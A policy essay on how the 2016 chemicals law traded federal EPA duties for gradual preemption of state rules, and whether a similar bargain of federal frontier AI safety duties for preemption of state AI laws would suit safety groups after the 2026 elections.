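The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA the power to restrict dangerous chemicals but made that power hard to use. EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out nearly all of the ban. After that, EPA rarely tried to restrict chemicals already on the market, and some states wrote their own rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1976 law preempted state restrictions only where EPA had issued certain rules or orders, so it left most of them in place.

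Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law, recalled that chemical makers supported stronger federal oversight largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026)). The law is named for Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat who by 2012 had introduced reform bills in five Congresses in a row (*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*). After he died in 2013, Republican David Vitter of Louisiana and Democrat Tom Udall of New Mexico took over. The House passed the final text 403 to 12, the Senate passed it by voice vote, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016. The stronger federal oversight and the limits on state laws both concerned chemicals, so the deal was closer to a compromise on one subject than to a vote trade.

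EPA now had to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines and make a finding on every new chemical before a company could manufacture it. In return, companies got preemption of state rules, but only one chemical at a time, as EPA acted on each.

| Stage for a high-priority chemical | Can a state add a restriction? |
|---|---|
| EPA has not yet set the scope of its evaluation | Yes |
| EPA is evaluating the chemical | No, unless EPA grants a waiver |
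| EPA misses the deadline for the evaluation | Yes |
| EPA has found an unreasonable risk but has no final rule in effect | Yes |
| EPA has found no unreasonable risk | No, for the uses it evaluated |
| EPA's final rule is in effect | No, for the uses it evaluated, unless the state copies the federal rule |

Suppose EPA names a solvent a high priority in January 2030. It has six months to publish the scope of its evaluation, and publishing the scope starts the pause on new state restrictions. EPA must finish the evaluation by January 2033, or by July with an extension. The pause ends at that deadline, whether or not EPA has finished. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has about two more years to issue a final rule, and states can act in the meantime. Once the rule takes effect, it displaces state restrictions on the same uses that differ from it, including many that states already have.

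Lawmakers preserved a good deal of state law. According to EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, states keep any action they took before April 22, 2016, and can keep acting under laws that were in effect on August 31, 2003. The second exception covers California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, so California can keep adding chemicals to its list. States can also still require companies to disclose information and can generally regulate air, water and waste. The pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated. During later pauses, a state can apply for a waiver, which EPA must grant if the state meets the conditions.

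### What EPA completed

The table shows how far EPA had got by late June 2026, based on a list in Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

| Chemicals | Latest legal date for the evaluations | Evaluations completed | Final rules issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10, chosen in 2016 | June 2020 | 10 | 5 |
| Next 20, chosen in 2019 | June 2023 | 10 | 0 |
| Next 5, chosen in 2024 | June 2028 | 0 | 0 |

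A court order requires EPA to finish the other ten evaluations in the second group by December 31, 2026. As of June, it had published full drafts for only three.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA set the scope of the first ten evaluations on time but met only one of the later deadlines. EPA also finished less than 10 percent of its reviews of new chemicals within the required 90 days. GAO blamed poor workforce planning, among other causes. EPA agreed to improve its planning but told GAO that its main problem was a lack of resources.

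The 2016 law required EPA to make a finding on every new chemical. According to a report on the agency's management problems, summarized by National Law Review, this duty increased EPA's workload about fivefold, and staffing had not kept pace. For fiscal 2027, EPA planned to cut the equivalent of another 61 full-time staff from its work under the law.

Industry fees were supposed to pay up to a quarter of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), EPA estimated in 2024 that the work cost $146.8 million a year, so a quarter would be $36.7 million. EPA collected no more than $5.5 million a year from 2019 to 2024, except in 2021, when new evaluations brought in $28.6 million.

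When EPA falls behind, it also collects its fees later. Manufacturers owe a combined $4.3 million for each evaluation, but the first half isn't due until 180 days after EPA publishes the final scope. As of June 2026, EPA hadn't published a final scope for any of the five newest chemicals. The pause on state action hadn't started for those chemicals either, so the companies were missing part of what they had bargained for.

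### Asbestos and the courts

Asbestos was one of the first ten chemicals. In March 2024, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law, EPA banned the ongoing uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies still imported. The rule didn't cover the asbestos already in older homes, schools and workplaces. Chemical companies sued because they thought the rule was too strict, while a union and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak.

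In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would reconsider the rule, but by June 2026 EPA was defending it, as Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. On November 19 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown that they had a right to sue. The court did not decide whether EPA's reasoning was sound. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls the rule the first asbestos ban under this law to outlast an appeal.

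EPA has lost cases over other rules. Two months earlier, the same court had thrown out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of risk it was based on. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the agency's analysis arbitrary and not supported by enough evidence. In May another appeals court had sent back a rule on a flame retardant because EPA hadn't justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated.

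The methylene chloride ruling shows an advantage of the 2016 law's design. Under that law, a federal rule overrides state restrictions, so when the court removed the rule, states presumably regained the power to restrict the uses it had covered. The law therefore works much as if it had a non-severability clause for each chemical.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 EPA proposed to leave some uses of a chemical and some kinds of exposure out of its evaluations (Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026)). It had not finished that change by late June 2026. Narrower evaluations would protect fewer people, but they would also override fewer state rules, because federal action overrides state rules only on the uses EPA has evaluated.

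EPA also postponed until May 2027 a deadline for companies to submit safety data on 16 chemicals, including benzene and vinyl chloride. Bloomberg Law's *Fewer Chemical Bans Foreseen in EPA’s Coming Risk Control Rules* (2026) predicted that the agency's next rules would ban fewer uses than earlier ones. Because a lenient federal rule displaces state laws just as fully as a strict one, delaying preemption until EPA acts protects the public if the agency does nothing, but not if its rules are too weak.

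EPA's power to collect fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave both sides a chance to reopen the bargain. Republicans on the committees in charge circulated two drafts that would renew the fees for about ten years and change other parts of the law. Democrats were unenthusiastic about both, and more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law. Congress put off the dispute by extending the fees only until December 11 as part of a stopgap funding law (Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

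### Whether the 2016 deal worked

Industry groups are disappointed mainly with the reviews of new chemicals. SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10*, which presents the views of the American Chemistry Council's president, says these reviews have stalled and warns that companies are developing products overseas instead. The National Association of Manufacturers calls the process broken but wants Congress to renew the fees. Companies still value preemption, the other half of the deal. Sarah Amick, a lawyer at the firm Wiley, told Bloomberg Law that it "remains critical" for manufacturers that sell worldwide.

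Attorneys general from several states had objected to the pause during the negotiations, fearing that neither level of government would act while EPA studied a chemical. The law's deadlines have limited that danger. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported in May that EPA had missed a key deadline, leaving states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, though few had written comparable rules for them. A state may see little point in a long rulemaking if a federal rule could soon displace its own. States have been much more active on PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick and waterproof products, and some, such as Maine and Minnesota, have passed broad bans on products containing them.

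The health group Toxic-Free Future thinks the law "unduly infringed" state authority but left enough for states to lead on many, if not most, chemicals. Freedhoff blames poor execution, especially a lack of funding, rather than preemption. Health groups seem to have made a reasonable deal, since states have so far lost fairly little in return for more federal rules. EPA had almost stopped restricting existing chemicals before 2016. It has since issued five major rules on chemicals from the first group, four of which courts haven't thrown out, though it is reconsidering some of them.

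That result depends on terms that AI bills may not include. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would displace state laws on AI development all at once, while the chemicals law displaces state rules only as EPA finishes its work on each substance. If state AI laws were also displaced only after federal rules were finished, developers would have a reason to want the agency to have enough staff. They would probably have a stronger reason than chemical companies have had, because few states have regulated the chemicals EPA is late on, while many are trying to regulate AI.

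But an AI law couldn't use the same timetable. Benzene doesn't change, so a three-year evaluation of it is slow but still useful. Developers often replace an AI model within months, so by the time an agency finished a three-year evaluation of one, few people would still be using it. An AI agency would have to write rules for kinds of models or risks and apply them quickly to each new release.

Preserving existing state laws would also be harder for AI. Chemical companies could accept Proposition 65 because they had operated under it for 30 years. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are all recent, and a cutoff date late enough to include them would preserve many of the rules that AI companies want Congress to override.

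## The proposed bargain between frontier AI safety rules and preemption

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium offered AI safety groups nothing in return for the state laws it would have blocked. That autumn two writers on AI policy, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, each proposed a trade in which Congress would place lasting duties on frontier AI developers and safety groups would accept preemption of many other state AI laws.

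People at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, called this the "grand bargain." In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht wrote that most people he spoke to there would have enacted it if they had the power, though each camp suspected the other of planning to cheat. Congress was much less keen on the idea.

### Ball's draft and Leicht's higher price

Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, set out his terms in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Companies with many users would have to publish a model specification, a document that describes how they intend a model to behave, with an annex on how they identify children and what they change for those users.

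The two thresholds cover different companies. Safe Superintelligence spends a lot on research and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system, so it would have to publish an account of its safety work but no model specification. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish only the specification.

In return, for three years states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates or mental health. The bar would cover only laws aimed at developers. A state could stop therapists from using a chatbot, but it couldn't make the chatbot's developer redesign it for local customers. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, and people could sue over harm under the common law. After three years the bar would end automatically, but the federal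 duties would continue.

These terms would not require a developer to run a particular test or hold back a dangerous model. Ball thought detailed government rules on frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He considered disclosure about as small a concession as companies could hope to make in exchange for three years of preemption.

A week later Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, endorsed the exchange in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but asked for more. California's SB 53 already gave safety groups much of what Ball offered, and Leicht didn't think they were worried enough about losing it to risk a break with their allies. He wanted at least "fairly hands-off pre-deployment testing" or some light regulation of the companies themselves. In return, safety groups would have to keep the federal rules narrow and accept preemption on a wider range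 of subjects.

### What the three state laws require

Safety groups would give up more in this bargain now than in 2025, because New York and Illinois have since joined California in enacting frontier AI laws. Both new laws follow California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

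Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The laws differ mainly on incidents, audits and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
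| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

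Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois then required audits by firms with no financial interest in the developer.

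None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and all three define a serious incident narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone is hurt, or if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fines are also small. Illinois can charge up to $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

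If Congress had passed Ball's bill at the end of 2025, states couldn't have enacted new disclosure mandates until the end of 2028. Illinois would probably have had to wait until then to pass its law, and Ball's outline includes no federal audits to replace the ones Illinois requires.

New York and Illinois also allow compliance with a federal law to satisfy some state requirements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state must designate federal laws with incident reporting and audit rules at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that follows a designated law then complies with the Illinois act. New York can also designate federal laws, but only for incident reports. So a strong federal law would spare companies some duplicate work even if Congress preempted no state laws. Preemption is worth most to companies if the federal law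 is weaker than the state laws, or if they fear what states will pass next.

### Whether voters would care about frontier risk

Leicht urged safety groups to make a deal quickly because he expected their influence to shrink. His first reason was that voters notice AI's effects on jobs and children, so politicians would write laws about those issues. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a bigger public issue. Many groups had united against the moratorium because it threatened the laws each of them cared about most, but a labor union has little reason to fight for frontier testing if it can get a bill on layoffs instead.

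Leicht was too pessimistic about how much attention AI safety would get. In September 2026, two AI safety bills reached the Senate floor and Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development.

He was closer to right about what the attention would produce. Both Senate bills failed, and California's governor signed many more bills that month on children's online safety than on AI evaluators and auditors. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two, so it's unclear how many of those voters were thinking about electricity bills and how many about an AI catastrophe.

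Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That seems about right, and it means that few voters base their vote on frontier safety even though many worry about it.

### Whose clauses get cut

AI safety groups could try adding clauses on frontier AI to popular bills on other subjects, such as child safety. Leicht thought this would fail because negotiators cut whatever has the least support. If a child safety bill needed one more vote, and dropping a clause on frontier testing would win that vote, the child safety groups would probably let the clause go.

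The record on packages mostly supports him. Neither Blackburn's 2025 agreement with Cruz nor her office's announcement of her 2026 package included anything specific on frontier safety.

Frontier safety rules have done better in bills of their own. Three states have passed such bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the one in Illinois, according to the Daily Herald. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida, Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released their longer draft. The act would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because the bill consists mostly of such duties, the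 audits don't need child safety groups or unions to defend them.

Leicht's argument also creates a problem for his own bargain. If safety groups are too weak to protect a clause in a child safety bill, they may also be too weak to protect a testing duty in a preemption bill, where companies would press directly for its removal. Leicht would answer that companies need the deal too, because AI is becoming less popular. But if companies want preemption badly enough to make concessions for it, safety groups have more influence than he assumes.

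### What the super PACs achieved

Leicht expected campaign money to make all this worse. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation and one national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor.

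Leicht imagined the network phoning congressional offices with a list of safety groups to avoid. Since few voters cared about frontier safety, most offices would have no reason to risk ignoring the call. The network might not be able to stop a popular AI bill, but it could get a frontier clause removed from one.

A week later he was less sure the money would work. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had frightened Congress partly because hardly anyone else cared about cryptocurrency. But he argued in *The Devil You Know* that many voters care about AI, and that a candidate can benefit from being seen as a target of big technology companies.

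AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan. The biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future, which is funded by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

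Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its only large expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The Intercept calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

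By White's (2026) count in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, according to her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, so the count mostly reflects crypto spending.

Democrats won the election so easily that it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Hashim thinks safety super PACs "won big," while Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Both could be true if the safety groups' winners were mainly Democrats. Election results also don't show whether members avoid safety groups for fear of attack ads, which is the kind of influence that worried Leicht most. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors can easily give more.

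But members who feared the network in 2025 have less reason to fear it now. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Dealing before the election or after it

Finally, Leicht wanted to hurry because he thought the midterms would make AI more partisan, and that even a Democratic Congress probably couldn't get a partisan bill through the Senate. January 2027 was also a long way off in a field where developers release new models every few months.

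A safety group deciding whether to wait can compare the two options with some invented numbers. Suppose the state laws are worth 3 to the group. A federal law on Ball's terms is worth 4 after subtracting what preemption takes away, and one with light testing is worth 6. If the group waits, it has a chance w of a stronger federal law worth 8 after the election, and otherwise keeps the state laws. Waiting also costs 1, because developers release more models in the meantime without federal rules. The value of waiting is

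8w + 3(1 − w) − 1 = 2 + 5w

The group should therefore accept Ball's terms only if w is below 40 percent, and Leicht's only if w is below 80 percent. Someone who put w at 20 percent in 2025 should have accepted either deal.

Nobody in power offered this bargain in 2025. House leaders and Trump spent the end of the year pursuing preemption without offering frontier safety rules in return. The first real legislative text to pair the two was Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft. So safety groups lost little by not making a deal in 2025, whether or not Leicht's advice was good.

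Then Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. If their senators stay united, they need only four Republican votes to end debate. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. At a w of 60 percent, waiting is worth 5, so Ball's terms are a bad deal and Leicht's are still a good one.

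The president can still veto such a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators instead of four, as well as 31 House Republicans, to override him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier, though Hashim more or less admits this is a guess. He bases it partly on AI companies softening their opposition and partly on the possibility that Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat.

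Leicht had warned that if the technology investors and executives around Trump lost influence, populists with a poorer understanding of AI would replace them. Safety groups might get stricter rules from the populists, but those rules would not necessarily reduce frontier risk.

Since the election, safety groups no longer need to concede much on preemption to win votes in Congress, but they may need to concede something to get Trump's signature. Companies also have more to fear from the states, because Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Smith describes a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares in the days after the vote and thinks investors may have expected tougher rules, although the Nvidia scandal was unfolding at the same time.

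### Where companies, officials and advocates stand

The AI companies are divided, and some of them support both state laws and a federal standard. OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's law in the summer of 2026, while people connected with OpenAI were funding Leading the Future's campaign for a single national rulebook. These positions are largely compatible, because a company can accept a state law that closely matches California's and still want Congress to prevent later state laws from differing.

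State officials object less to federal rules than to losing their own. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation," Capitol News Illinois reported. He would presumably object to a weaker federal law.

Safety groups haven't accepted the exchange on the terms offered so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft.

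Free-market groups see Trump's veto as their best protection. Writing for the Cato Institute on November 13, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Democrats would have to write light rules if they wanted Trump to sign them. Such rules would bring Congress back to something like Ball's draft.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on December 1, Trahan argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 for a friendlier president. But her party hasn't settled who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work.

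### Breaking with allies

Child safety groups, unions and artists helped safety groups defeat the moratorium. Ball's terms would require safety groups to trade away some of these allies' laws. He would bar state laws on four subjects, and three of them (pricing, discrimination and mental health) matter more to those allies than to anyone worried about catastrophe. Unions and consumer advocates attacked the June 2026 draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

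Leicht replied that loyalty alone doesn't produce frontier AI laws. He suggested starting in private, with the groups least tied to the coalition, and committing publicly only once a deal looked likely. Other groups could voice "mild alibi reservations" while quietly telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the deal. Congress could handle some of the allies' concerns, such as child safety, in separate bills.

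The secrecy is the weakest part of his plan. Blackburn lost the support of child safety groups in 2025 partly because she and Cruz wrote their protections without them. If allies found out that a safety group's public objections were insincere, they would have good reason not to trust it again, even if the deal failed. Safety groups could avoid this by backing a deal that preempts only state laws on how companies develop frontier models. Companies would then get less, so they would presumably concede less in return.

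### Giving up laws that already exist

In June 2025 the law professor Peter Salib defended the RAISE Act against critics who preferred to wait for federal rules. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) accepted that a uniform federal law might be better but saw no sign that Congress would pass one. He argued that a single state law couldn't create a patchwork and that other states could copy it.

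Salib's forecast was good. Eighteen months later, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law, while New York and Illinois had largely copied California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework. But Salib was arguing against preemption that offered no safety rules in return, so his case is weaker against a bill that combines preemption with federal duties.

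It is also too early to say whether the state laws work. California's has been in force for less than a year, and the other two haven't taken effect. The laws might produce careful documents but little change in how developers behave. A federal testing duty could be worth more than all three, but safety groups would be comparing it with laws whose effects they don't yet know.

### Getting a weak law, or losing state power for good

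A federal duty can be weak from the start or become weak later. Ball's bill would let each developer choose its own precautions. Leicht's proposed testing would go further, but "hands-off" testing might only require a company to show its results to an agency that can't stop the release. An agency could also fall behind, as EPA did with chemicals after 2016. Congress could guard against that, as it partly did for chemicals, by delaying preemption until the testing rules are in force. It could also end preemption if the agency stops enforcing them.

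The last objection is that states may never get their power back. Salib noted that Congress can always preempt state laws later if they become a problem. Reversing preemption is harder, because supporters of state laws would need 60 senators and a president willing to sign.

Ball's expiry date largely resolves this objection. The bar on state rules would lapse after three years while the companies' own duties continued, so the companies would need votes to renew it, and safety groups could ask for something in return. The companies might ask for the same bill to end their disclosure duties. Until the bar expired, a state that discovered a new danger in the first year could do little about it except under its general laws. If Congress enacted the bar early in 2027, it would expire early in 2030, and the next president would help decide whether to renew it.
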